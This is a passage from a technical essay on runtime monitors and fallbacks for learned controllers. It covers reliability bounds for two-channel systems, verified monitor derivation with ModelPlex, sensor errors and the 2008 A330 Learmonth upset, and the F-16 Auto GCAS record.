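Another design that Foo describes, the *recovery block*, shows how much the check matters. The system runs one version, tests its output, and tries the next version if the output fails. With a perfect test and three complex versions, each given a third of the effort, the formula gives 0.983, slightly more than for the simple core. Foo reports Sha's warning that a perfect test is hard to obtain in practice.

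Sorting is a case where the output is easy to check. The Illinois slides describe a student who can certainly write bubble sort, which is slow, but has only a 50% chance of writing the faster quicksort correctly. A correct, fast program earns an A, a correct, slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. The student should write both, run quicksort, check its output, and use bubble sort if the check fails. This gives a 50% chance of an A and no risk of an F. The check is rarely this simple for a physical plant, because it has to predict the plant's future behavior.

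### Possible perfection and Sizewell B

Sha's formula assigns every component a failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, treat the simple component differently, for a reason that goes back to Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of its two protection systems, or channels, can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its own redundancy. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. The requirement was that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, or occasions when the reactor needs shutting down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and it does not need software to work correctly.

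#### Why two failure rates cannot be multiplied

Two channels can fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, because some demands are hard for both. Suppose that 1 demand in 100 is hard, and that each channel independently fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than the 1 in a million expected if failures were independent across all demands. Experiments with separately developed programs have also shown that engineers cannot assume independent failures.

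Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. They call a channel *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly selected demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
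2. A perfect channel never fails, so B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. At worst, an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is perfect was a fact before the demand arrived. Given pA and pB, the selection of a demand has no influence on it, so these two probabilities can be multiplied.

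The bound is pA × pB. Hard demands no longer invalidate the calculation, because the third step already uses the worst case for how the failures coincide.

At Sizewell B, pA would be 1 in 1,000. If, for illustration, assessors put the chance of a design fault in the hard-wired secondary system at 1%, the two systems together would fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000. This calculation covers design faults but not hardware failures. Littlewood and Rushby say that the secondary system's simplicity might have made a claim of perfection possible, and that regulators might accept high confidence in its perfection but not certainty.

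#### Where pB comes from

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the two probabilities with two urns. One contains every demand the system could face, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other contains every program that a comparable team could have produced for B with the same methods, with a black ball for each flawed program. Building B amounts to drawing one ball from the second urn. Nobody can repeat the development enough times to measure the proportion of black balls, so pB, the probability that B is flawed, has to be a judgement. A precise specification, a proof that the program satisfies it and a clean test record can all support a low value.

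Successful tests may add less confidence that a program is perfect than one would expect. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite series of them adds none. A program with a tiny failure probability would be about as likely to produce a long clean record. They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below some small ε. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives about a 99% chance of no failure in all 100 demands.

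With pB now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

pA × pB + ε(1 − pB).

With the figures above, this is about 1.1 in 10,000, eleven times the bound for true perfection. Quasi-perfection is easier to support with tests, but the extra term can exceed the product, so a strong claim about the whole system requires a very small ε.

#### Dependent beliefs

Assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and their beliefs about the two tend to move together. Seeing the software fail may persuade an assessor that the problem is harder than they thought, and so lower their confidence in the hard-wired channel as well. Suppose the assessor thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.002. If it is hard, they are 0.0018 and 0.018. Multiplying the averages, 0.001 and 0.01, gives 1 in 100,000, but the correct figure is the average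 of the two products, about 1.6 in 100,000.

The correction is small here but grows if the assessor's beliefs are more spread out. Littlewood and Rushby show that three numerical estimates are enough for a cautious bound under plausible assumptions. Zhao and colleagues describe later work that needs only the assessor's separate beliefs about pA and pB but gives a more pessimistic answer.

#### Applying the bound to a learned controller

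For the car, A is the network and B is the monitor and fallback together. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a single control cycle as a demand, because successive demands have to be independent. A whole approach to a wall would be a better choice of demand.

If the monitor is fixed, retraining the network changes pA but not pB. A team that knows nothing about its new network has to assume that pA is 1, which makes the bound equal to pB. If pB is 1%, the bound is a thousand times worse than the Sizewell figure. The logical proof about the monitor still holds after retraining, but a numerical claim about the system's reliability needs new evidence about the network. Hobbs and colleagues similarly expect runtime assurance to add to confidence in the primary controller, not to substitute for it.

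The bound also covers only missed interventions. Because either channel can shut the reactor down, adding a second channel makes a missed shutdown less likely but an unwanted one more likely. If one channel causes an unwanted shutdown once in ten years and the other once in twenty, the plant can expect up to three in twenty years. Littlewood and Rushby analyse unwanted interventions separately from missed ones, then combine the two analyses for aircraft in which a simple monitor checks a complex system. Unlike an unwanted shutdown, which leaves a reactor in a safe state, an unwanted manoeuvre can endanger an aircraft.

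### Whether the complexity has only moved

The monitor may look simple only because the difficult work is elsewhere: in computing the safe set, in the plant model and in the sensors. Sha's formula gives a rough idea of how much that would matter. A core with half the budget scores 0.905, no better than the single complex version, once its complexity reaches 5. The advantage is therefore gone if everything the guarantee relies on is at least half as complex as the full controller.

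For most plants, the safe set is much harder to find than the car's. The search can be as complicated as necessary because it happens before deployment, provided that a verifier checks the result. This works only for plants that the verifier can handle.

Interpreting sensor data can add more complexity than a simple monitor removes. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, compares two ways to locate a model car on a track. With a distance sensor on each side, a couple of operations turn the readings into a position. An overhead camera requires a collection of vision libraries and a model of the scene. Crenshaw redesigned the vision software in a laboratory where remote-controlled cars were colliding. Her version reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and included a confidence estimate, so that other components could stop a car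 whose position was uncertain. On a real road, the distance to an obstacle may come from a trained vision network, in which case the monitor depends on a learned component.

Small pieces of sensor software can also contribute to accidents. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in angle-of-attack data. That software had no diverse backup, and they conclude that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

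The best reply is that these objections apply equally to a directly verified network. Such a network also reads sensors, and its proof relies on a plant model and an invariant, as the highway study shows. A monitor removes the need to trust the controller, but everything else must still be trusted.

### When the plant or the requirement is wrong

Keeping the monitor fixed is an advantage when the network changes but the plant does not. Suppose the car's brakes wear until they slow it by 6 m/s every second instead of 8. The proof assumed the original brakes, so it no longer covers this car, which now needs 33 m to stop from 20 m/s. The unchanged monitor still intervenes 26 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

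Part of the remedy is to use variables instead of fixed numbers in the proof. The envelope of Prebet and colleagues is safe for any braking strength, reaction time and speed limit that satisfy a few stated conditions. If the brakes wear, engineers can enter a lower braking strength without redoing the proof. They could also use the lowest acceptable value from the start, but the vehicle would then have to allow more room to stop. In either case, someone has to notice if the actual braking strength falls below the value entered.

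A change in what a command does is harder to handle. In the highway study's written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator supplied with the study, it lowered the car's target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. The proof was correct for the specification but did not apply to the simulator. Prebet and colleagues found the mismatch by examining the simulator by hand, then trained new networks on a different setting.

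A monitor can be proved correct and still be unsafe if its requirement is wrong. If the requirement mentions only the wall, a monitor that meets it perfectly will let the car hit a pedestrian. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by defining perfection in terms of critical failures rather than the detailed written requirements, which are often wrong. A machine-checked proof of the code therefore cannot bring pB down to zero, because the requirement may not describe the real danger.

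Defenders reply that a mistake is easier to spot in a short requirement. A security catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduced on myctrl.tools, similarly states that reduced complexity makes it easier to see whether a design captures the intended policy. This argument is persuasive for a rule such as "stay 30 metres apart". It is less persuasive when the short version leaves out much of what people want to prevent, and it doesn't help with requirements that nobody can state. Crenshaw adds that the architecture is useless for a problem whose functions do not divide into a minimal set and a desired set.

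### The aircraft standard ASTM F3269

ASTM International's standard F3269 applies this division of trust to aircraft. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems more generally. The standard calls the unverified part the complex function and allows developers to assure it less rigorously than its hazards would otherwise demand. But the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which it calls the recovery function, must reach the level of assurance that those hazards require. The monitor must detect an approaching violation early enough for the recovery to work, and the recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe once it takes over. Developers must also ensure that a failure of the complex function cannot disable the monitor, the switch or the recovery function.

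## How the proof can fail in software, model and sensors

A developer who meets the aircraft standard still has a guarantee with conditions attached. The induction behind the switching rule proves that the plant never breaks a limit, provided that:

1. The code on board computes the same rule as the one in the proof.
2. The plant moves as the model predicts.
3. The monitor knows the state.
4. The fallback takes effect within the time that the proof allows.

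None of these four assumptions is about the network. If one of them is false, the car can hit the wall even though every step of the proof is correct.

### From the proved model to the running code

Proving a rule correct does not rule out errors in the code that implements it, such as a plus sign typed for a minus. ModelPlex, the tool that supplied the condition in the highway study, removes the need to translate the rule into code by hand. It starts from a model already proved safe and derives the run-time check from it by further proof steps (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016).

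The toy car from the highway study, which must keep its position p above zero, is a convenient example. The proved control model has two instructions: choose any velocity v, then continue only if p + Tv > 0, where T is the longest time between two runs of the controller. Let v⁺ be the velocity that the real controller has just chosen. The monitor has to establish whether the model could have made the same choice. The derivation goes as follows:

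1. ModelPlex states the question as a formula: some run of the control model starts from the present values and ends with the velocity equal to v⁺.
2. It replaces each instruction with its logical meaning. "Choose any velocity" becomes "there is a v", and the test becomes a condition on v. The formula now reads "there is a v such that p + Tv > 0 and v = v⁺".
3. Because v has to equal v⁺, ModelPlex substitutes one for the other, which leaves p + T·v⁺ > 0.

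With p = 5 and T = 0.5, a velocity of −8 gives 5 − 4 = 1 and passes, but −12 gives 5 − 6 = −1 and fails, so the fallback's command goes to the motor instead. The complete check in the paper by Prebet and colleagues also requires the controller to leave the position variable alone and reset its clock to zero.

Deciding whether a formula of this kind holds for all values can take time that grows doubly exponentially with its length, while evaluating it for particular numbers takes time proportional to its length. ModelPlex does the slow step before deployment, so the monitor only has to do arithmetic.

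Such a check is easy to get wrong when written by hand, even for a small model. Mitsch and Platzer describe two possible mistakes using a water tank whose controller sets the flow. The first is to require a clock reading of zero at the next measurement because the model sets the clock to zero at the start of each period. The clock runs during the period, so the check should accept any reading between zero and the longest permitted period. The second is to check that the water level is non-negative at only one end of the period, when it must be non-negative at both.

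Even a correct formula can give the wrong answer on a computer, because the proof uses real numbers and the processor rounds. For example, when p = 2.1, T = 0.7 and v⁺ = −3, the exact sum is zero, so the command should fail. Standard double-precision arithmetic gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is positive, so the command passes. An error of this size would hardly matter to a real car, but the proof no longer applies to the program. To fix this, Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic, which represents each number by a lower and an upper bound. The monitor accepts a comparison only if it holds for every value between the bounds, so it errs on the side of caution.

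VeriPhy extends the chain of proofs to executable code. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes proving the interval arithmetic correct in a second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, and using a verified checker for the safety proofs that KeYmaera X exports. These steps make a bug in KeYmaera X less likely to go undetected. Engineers still have to trust the processor and the electronics that connect it to the sensors and motors.

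### Comparing the motion with the model

When a correct program approves a command, the command is known to be safe only in the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof covers the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. Work before deployment cannot settle whether the model is adequate, so ModelPlex derives a second check, the *model monitor*, from the equations of motion.

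The model monitor compares two successive measurements. If the toy car starts at p = 5 with a velocity of −8, it should be at p = 1 after half a second. Suppose the sensor measures p = 0.6 instead. The car has broken no limit, but it has moved at a speed of 8.8 instead of 8, which is inconsistent with the model, so the monitor hands control to the fallback.

This evidence is useful, but it comes after the car has moved. If the real velocity had been −11, the car would have been at −0.5 by the next measurement, and the monitor would have detected the broken assumption and the broken limit together. Unlike a bad number in a program, which can be discarded before anything uses it, a physical movement cannot be undone. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that a fallback can recover from such a violation if it intervenes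 from the state in which the violation began. But the plant has left that state by the time the monitor detects the violation.

A second difficulty is that the fallback's proof uses the same model. If the brakes are weaker than modelled, full braking may not stop the car from states that the monitor accepts. Switching to the fallback is still sensible, because it is probably the best action available, but it is no longer proved to work. Justified Speculative Control, a shielding method that Prebet and colleagues describe, instead restricts the learned controller only while the surroundings behave as modelled. This is logically consistent, since the check has no proof behind it elsewhere, but in a car whose brakes still work, I would rather switch to the fallback.

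The model monitor can also miss a fault until an emergency. Suppose a wet road limits the scaled car's braking to 0.8 instead of 1. If the network never brakes harder than 0.5, the car decelerates exactly as the model predicts, and every comparison passes. The monitor can detect the weaker grip only when the fallback brakes fully in front of the wall. An occasional hard braking test on an empty stretch of road would reveal the problem earlier, but only for the road surface tested.

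### Bounded disturbances and robust invariants

The better protection is to allow for the error in advance. Engineers add a *disturbance* to the model, an unknown influence that may take any value within stated bounds. A *robust invariant* is a condition that stays true under the fallback for every disturbance within those bounds.

For the scaled car, let b be the deceleration that full braking actually delivers, somewhere between 0.8 and 1. The original invariant, h = 2d − v² ≥ 0, no longer works. Under full braking h changes at the rate −2v(1 − b), which is −0.4v when b is 0.8, so a car on the boundary drifts out of the safe set. Replacing the 2 by 1.6 gives

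h = 1.6d − v² ≥ 0,

which changes at the rate 2v(b − 0.8) under full braking. This is never negative for any permitted b while the car moves toward the wall, so the new condition is a robust invariant. It describes a smaller safe set, because the car must now be able to stop with its weakest brakes.

The switching distance grows accordingly. At speed 1, the original rule intervenes at a distance of 0.71. This allows for one period of full throttle, which brings the car 0.105 closer and raises its speed to 1.1. Stopping from 1.1 with a deceleration of 0.8 takes a distance of 1.1²/1.6 = 0.756. Adding the 0.105 covered at full throttle, the robust rule intervenes at about 0.86.

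The proof assumes the bound of 0.8, which engineers have to choose from tests and judgement. A lower bound covers more roads but increases the intervention distance, to about 1.32 for a bound of 0.5 and 3.13 for a bound of 0.2, as on ice. If the team sets the bound low enough for every road it can imagine, the car will hardly drive, but with a higher bound the guarantee won't hold on roads outside it.

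ModelPlex applies the same idea to single commands through a third check, the *prediction monitor*. Suppose the toy car's real velocity can exceed the commanded one by up to 10%. From p = 5, a command of −9.5 satisfies the basic check, because the car would be at 5 − 4.75 = 0.25 by the next check. At 10% more speed, the car would cover 5.225 in that time, so the prediction monitor rejects the command. If the prediction monitor accepted the previous command and the deviation stayed within its bound, the plant is still safe when the model monitor raises an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer concede that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model without limit.

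A model monitor needs bounds, or it would raise constant alarms. The water-tank model ignores how the water level affects the flow, so an exact comparison would fail almost every time. For disturbances in the actuators, such as slipping wheels, the 2018 extension by Mitsch and Platzer tests whether some disturbance within the bounds explains the observed motion. For the scaled car, the bounds allow full braking to produce a deceleration between 0.8 and 1. If the car brakes fully for one period and slows from 1 to 0.92, its deceleration was 0.8, which is within the bounds. If it slows only to 0.95, its deceleration was 0.5, which no allowed disturbance explains.

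### When measurements carry errors

So far we have assumed that the monitor receives the exact distance and speed. Suppose instead that each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1. When the measured speed is 1, the car may really be moving at 1.1, and the wall may be 0.1 closer than measured. The rule requires a distance of 0.835 at speed 1.1, and the distance error adds another 0.1, so the monitor must act at a measured distance of about 0.94 instead of 0.71. For this car, the worst case is always the shortest possible distance combined with the highest possible speed. For other plants, finding the worst case may require a search over all the states consistent with the readings.

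A fallback that only brakes is less affected by sensor error because it issues the same command whatever the readings are. A fallback that steers has to choose a command that works for every state the car might be in, given the readings.

In Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 method, the proof done before deployment must show that the invariant holds for *every* true state compatible with the readings. During operation, the monitor checks only whether the model allows *some* pair of true states that fits two successive readings, because one such pair is enough to show that the readings do not contradict the model.

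Comparing only successive readings can miss slow drift. In the aircraft example, the model assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed, and the sensor may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. Two successive readings of a constant speed can therefore differ by 0.2, so the comparison accepts any change up to that size. These changes can add up, so after n steps the comparison guarantees only that the true value has stayed within 0.2(n + 1) of what it should be, which is 2.2 after ten steps.

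Keeping a history solves this. Suppose the readings are 0.58, 0.45 and 0.30. The first puts the true speed between 0.48 and 0.68, and the second between 0.35 and 0.55, so only speeds from 0.48 to 0.55 fit both. The third allows 0.20 to 0.40, which is outside that range. Each pair of successive readings passes the check because they differ by less than 0.2, but no constant speed fits all three. The monitor needs to store only the current range, which tends to shrink as long as the readings are accurate to within 0.1. This method does not distinguish between the other aircraft slowing down and a sensor fault.

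These allowances make the check longer. When Mitsch and Platzer included sensor error in a train-control model, the derived formula grew from 74 operators to 206. The formula is still tiny compared with a neural network, but a deployed monitor is larger than the one in a textbook proof.

The proofs also assume *non-faulty* sensors, whose errors never exceed the stated bound. Mitsch and Platzer rely on other software to compare several sensors and remove readings that break this assumption.

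### Interval observers

When a sensor drops out briefly, or a variable has no sensor, the monitor has to calculate a range for the missing value. An *interval observer* does this by simulating two copies of the plant alongside the real one, with one copy always at or below the true state and the other always at or above it. Each new measurement corrects both copies. The monitor applies its rule to the worst state in the range between them.

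Suppose both of the car's sensors stop reporting just after showing that it is 5 from the wall and moving at a speed of at most 1.1. A state-only monitor must allow for full throttle from then on. After 1.1 units of time, the car could be as close as 3.19 and as fast as 2.2. The rule requires a distance of 2.87 at that speed, so the network may continue. At the next check, 0.1 later, the car could be at 2.96 with a speed of 2.3, and the rule requires 3.12, so the fallback applies the brakes. If the network had held the car at speed 1, the car would be 3.8 from the wall and in no danger.

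Loose bounds therefore reduce performance before they reduce safety. If they keep widening even while measurements arrive, the fallback takes over permanently. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) gives one set of conditions that keeps the true state between the observer's bounds, and a further condition that limits the gap between them. Without the further condition, the bounds could grow to infinity and become useless for monitoring. The paper uses linear programming to find suitable correction terms and tests the method on an adaptive cruise control system.

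Xiang's observer uses the network's weights, so it is not a black-box monitor. To bound a neuron's output from above, it multiplies the positive weights by the upper bounds of the inputs and the negative weights by the lower bounds. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and inputs between 0 and 1 has a weighted sum between −3 and 2. After retraining the network, a team would have to rebuild the bounding networks that do these calculations. However, if the network's only inputs are the measurements, the observer's design does not depend on the network. The equations also assume the measurements are exact, so sensor noise would need an extra allowance.

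### Estimating the state with a neural network

The allowance for sensor error works only if engineers can justify the bound on that error. For a radar or a wheel-speed sensor, they can do this by testing the device and studying its physics. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the bound is a claim about how the network behaves, and the monitor was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

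Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 20 m away, but the estimator reports the distance as 40 m. The monitor requires at least 27.8 m, so it leaves the network in control. The car can no longer stop before the wall, even though the formula, the code and the fallback are all correct.

A direct proof about the estimator would need a mathematical description of every image in which the wall is 20 m away, in any light and weather, and nobody has one. Tests can only estimate how often the error stays within a given bound. If it stays within 2 m on 99.9% of images and the monitor makes ten checks a second, the monitor still gets a bad reading every 100 seconds on average. The bad readings may also come in long runs, because if the estimator misjudges the distance to a wall in one image, it will probably misjudge it in the next.

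Comparing the distance estimates with the car's motion catches sudden jumps but not a constant error. An estimate that is always 20 m too long shrinks at the right rate as the car approaches, so it passes every comparison until the car hits the wall. A separate, simpler distance sensor is a better defence, even if it covers only the last 50 m. The guarantee can then depend on a device whose errors engineers can bound, while the controller keeps using the camera network.

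### Sensors shared by the monitor and the controller

Separate devices matter for conventional sensors too. Suppose the network and the monitor read the same speed sensor, and it reports 0.5 when the car is moving at 1. The network may speed up in response to the low reading. The monitor uses the same reading, so it doesn't intervene until the wall is about 0.24 away, and the car hits the wall at a speed of more than 0.7. This is a *common failure*, in which one fault both makes the dangerous action more likely and disables the protection against it. It invalidates any calculation that treats the controller and the monitor as two independent protections.

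Having several sensors helps only if the software combines their readings well. On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth, Western Australia, when it suddenly pitched nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because the manoeuvre threw them against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011).

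The aircraft had three units that measured, among other things, the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. One unit had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. The other two worked normally throughout.

The flight control computers normally used the average of the first two units and limited how quickly that average could change. If either unit strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers ignored both current values and held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. The computers rejected a unit for the rest of the flight if it stayed wrong for more than one second. After the 1.2 seconds, they took one new average of the first two units without limiting its rate of change or comparing it with the third unit.

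That single unguarded sample was the flaw. A first spike started the holding period but lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. A second spike was present when the period ended. The true angle was about 2.3°, but the faulty unit reported 50.6°, and the computers accepted the average, about 26°. The median of the three units would have stayed near 2.3° throughout, although a median also fails if two units go wrong together.

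Two automatic protections then responded to the apparent danger of a stall, as a state-based monitor is designed to do. One commanded 4° of nose-down elevator and the other 6°, and the computers added the two commands. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' control inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Both responses would have been appropriate if the angle had really been 26°, but the state was false, so they endangered an aircraft that had been safe.

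The aircraft's flight control computers also had an internal check, but it acted only after the dive had begun. Each computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel, which calculated the elevator position separately. Both processed data from the same faulty unit in the same way, and their results differed only because they sampled the data at slightly different moments. Because of this difference, the first computer lost control of the elevators about two seconds into the dive. Another computer took over, using the same algorithm and data, and commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first.

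Peer reviews, a formal safety assessment, tests and simulations had failed to find the flaw. The ATSB described the algorithm as generally very effective, and knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw had caused such a dive. The manufacturer had considered two units failing at once and judged it extremely improbable, but had missed the possibility of a single unit failing in a particular timing pattern. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm. The case matters to anyone building a monitor because proofs about measurement error assume non-faulty sensor data, and the flaw was in the software meant to guarantee it.

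Al-Eryani (2026) argues in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that when someone falsifies measurements, the guarantee holds only if enough trustworthy measurements remain to tell whether the plant is inside its safe region.

### A fallback that starts in time

The last assumption is that the controller runs on time, and the 34 drone crashes in the SOTER simulations happened because it didn't. For the toy car at p = 5, a velocity of −8 is acceptable because the controller will run again within 0.5 seconds. If the computer is busy and the next run comes after 0.7 seconds, the car has already passed zero. ModelPlex's model monitor checks the elapsed time, but if the program runs late, this check is late too. A separate hardware timer that applies the brakes when the monitor misses its deadline would avoid this problem, provided that the proof allows for the timer's own delay.

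The fallback also needs working actuators. It normally uses the same brakes as the network, so if a leak in the brake line disables them, switching to the fallback on time doesn't help.

Delays, weak brakes and sensor errors each make the effects of the others worse. The table gives the measured distance at which the monitor must intervene when the scaled car's measured speed is 1.

| What the rule allows for | Intervention distance |
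|---|---|
| No errors | 0.71 |
| Brakes that deliver only 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Errors of 0.1 in speed and in distance | 0.94 |
| A fallback that starts one period late | 0.94 |
| All three together | 1.40 |

Adding the three separate increases to 0.71 gives only 1.32. The combined figure is larger because the car may start faster than measured and accelerate for longer, and the weak brakes then have to remove all the extra speed. A team that calculates each allowance separately and adds them up will therefore set the boundary too close to the wall.

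## False alarms, lost performance and the record of Auto GCAS

Every allowance for weak brakes, sensor error or delay makes the monitor intervene farther from the wall, without weakening the safety proof. A monitor that never lets the network drive is useless but can be proved safe in the same way as a good one, so engineers have to measure separately how much a monitor reduces performance.

### Errors in both directions

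Hobbs and colleagues describe two errors. A *missed detection* is a failure to notice an imminent violation, and a *false alarm* is an intervention when no violation is imminent. If the assumptions of its proof hold, a monitor has no missed detections, so all its errors are false alarms. The state-only rule produces false alarms by design, because it brakes even when the network was about to brake.

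The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the plant. A lift door must almost never close on a person, but staying open unnecessarily only inconveniences passengers. In a fighter jet, an unnecessary pull-up interrupts the mission. Even a tiny false-alarm rate per check can produce far more false alarms than real emergencies. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm in a million checks means one about every 28 hours. If a real emergency occurs once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 false alarms for every real one.

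Hobbs and colleagues suggest four measures for comparing monitors:

- how long the fallback is in control, in seconds or time steps
- how much the monitor changes the command
- whether it intervenes close to the limit and stays out of the way elsewhere
- how large the safe set is, since a larger one leaves the normal controller more room

The scaled car's safe set, where it can still stop, contains 92% of the states with a speed between 0 and 1 and a distance of up to 2 from the wall. The state-only rule lets the network drive in 86% of all the states in this range, and the rule with all three allowances from the last table lets it drive in 65%.

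The measures can rank the same designs differently. A filter that changes commands as little as possible may be active for a long time but alter little, while a switch to full braking is brief but changes the command drastically. Comparing how long the fallback is in control is also fair only if the monitors guard the same controller, because a network that often approaches unsafe states will trigger any monitor more than one that rarely does.

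### How Auto GCAS decides

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the longest operational record of the monitors discussed here. The US Air Force introduced it on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system projects the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights plus a safety buffer. If the two intersect, the system performs its only manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g.

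An F-16 diving at 200 m/s and 45° with its wings level loses roughly 300 m before a 5g pull-up brings it to level flight. Gravity cancels up to 1g of the pull, which leaves about 4g to bend the flight path into a curve with a radius of about 1,000 m. If the aircraft first has to roll upright and this takes a second, it loses another 140 m.

Auto GCAS uses only one manoeuvre, so engineers can verify it in advance and an older flight computer can handle the calculation. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots viewed the system very positively because the manoeuvre, a roll and pull-up, matched their own training.

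### Three requirements in order

The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say the order was critical to the system's acceptance, though it seems backwards for a collision-avoidance system.

"Do no harm" covers damage that the monitor could cause. If the navigation unit fails and the system has the wrong direction for up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS must therefore stay inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed. It must not start a recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack, and the pilot must be able to interrupt any manoeuvre. "Do not interfere" covers normal flying. The terrain map must be accurate enough to avoid needless pull-ups, and the pilot must be able to choose a level of protection or turn the system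 off.

These rules allow some missed detections by design. If an aircraft is too slow for the recovery, the pilot gets a warning instead of protection. The justification is that a monitor is active on every flight, while the accident it prevents is rare, so even occasional harm from the monitor could outweigh its benefit.

False alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance because pilots can switch the system off. In a psychological study during the system's development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Suppose one system prevents every crash while it is on, but annoyed pilots switch it off for a fifth of their flying time. If potential crashes are spread evenly over all flying time, it prevents 80% of them. A less cautious system that misses 5% of crashes but stays on all the time prevents 95%. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless found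 that having an off switch increased pilots' trust. Test pilots also trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable.

### The 1.5-second criterion

To set a limit on false alarms, the developers had to define when a recovery starts too early. They call a recovery *nuisance-free* if it starts after an alert pilot would have pulled up. They measure timing by the *time available*, which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground and grows the earlier the recovery starts.

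In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. The developers concluded that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available was nuisance-free. In the dive calculated above, the aircraft descends at about 140 m/s, so it loses about 210 m of height in 1.5 seconds.

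Under this criterion, the recovery has to start within the last 1.5 seconds before the time available reaches zero. All the allowances for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path have to fit into that window. Pilots who fly low on purpose need an even narrower window, so the system has two modes. The normal mode has buffers that suit most flying, and the minimum mode has smaller buffers, which give less protection.

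### The rescue of May 2016 and the count since

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9g and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot could not hear the recorded cockpit warnings about his altitude and then to pull up, or his instructor, who was watching from another aircraft and ordered him three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so it would have fallen about 1,350 feet further if the system had acted 1.5 seconds later.

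Air & Space Forces Magazine appears to describe the same incident, which it dates to 5 May, and credits the system with saving four pilots by then. It adds that the test squadron was still testing fixes to problems found in the field. A later count, in a US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) article on the final report of the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, is 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved since 2014. The article is undated, and the total may have risen since.

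The Auto GCAS rescues are good evidence that a simple monitor can save lives, but counting them doesn't measure the system's success rate or its false alarms. To work out a success rate, we would also need to know how many crashes the system failed to prevent, and whether it was off, inhibited or too late in each.

### From a pilot to a network

Auto GCAS protects human pilots, but its prediction, recovery and ranking of requirements would also work for a neural network, because none of them depends on who is flying. Engineers would need to replace the 1.5-second figure, which is based on what pilots find comfortable. They could record how late the network turns away from danger on flights that end safely, and set the monitor to intervene later than that.

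A monitor for a learned controller may also have to intervene more often than Auto GCAS, which hardly ever acts because a conscious, trained pilot rarely flies at the ground by mistake. A network might make the same mistake every day, and the F-16 record does not show how well a monitor and its fallback would cope with such frequent interventions.

A test on robots supports putting "do no harm" first for learned controllers too. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested several learned robot controllers with a filter that uses an exact simulator to look ahead. The share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of controller and benchmark, but the filter also made up to seven safe runs unsafe per combination. In one set of 500 runs, it made 122 unsafe runs safe and seven safe runs unsafe, which raised the share of safe runs from 40.4% to 63.4%. The benefit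 far outweighs the harm here, but if the controller were already safe on nearly every run, seven new failures could outnumber the runs the filter made safe.

A network also differs from a pilot in that engineers can train it from the start with the monitor in place.

### Training with a monitor in place

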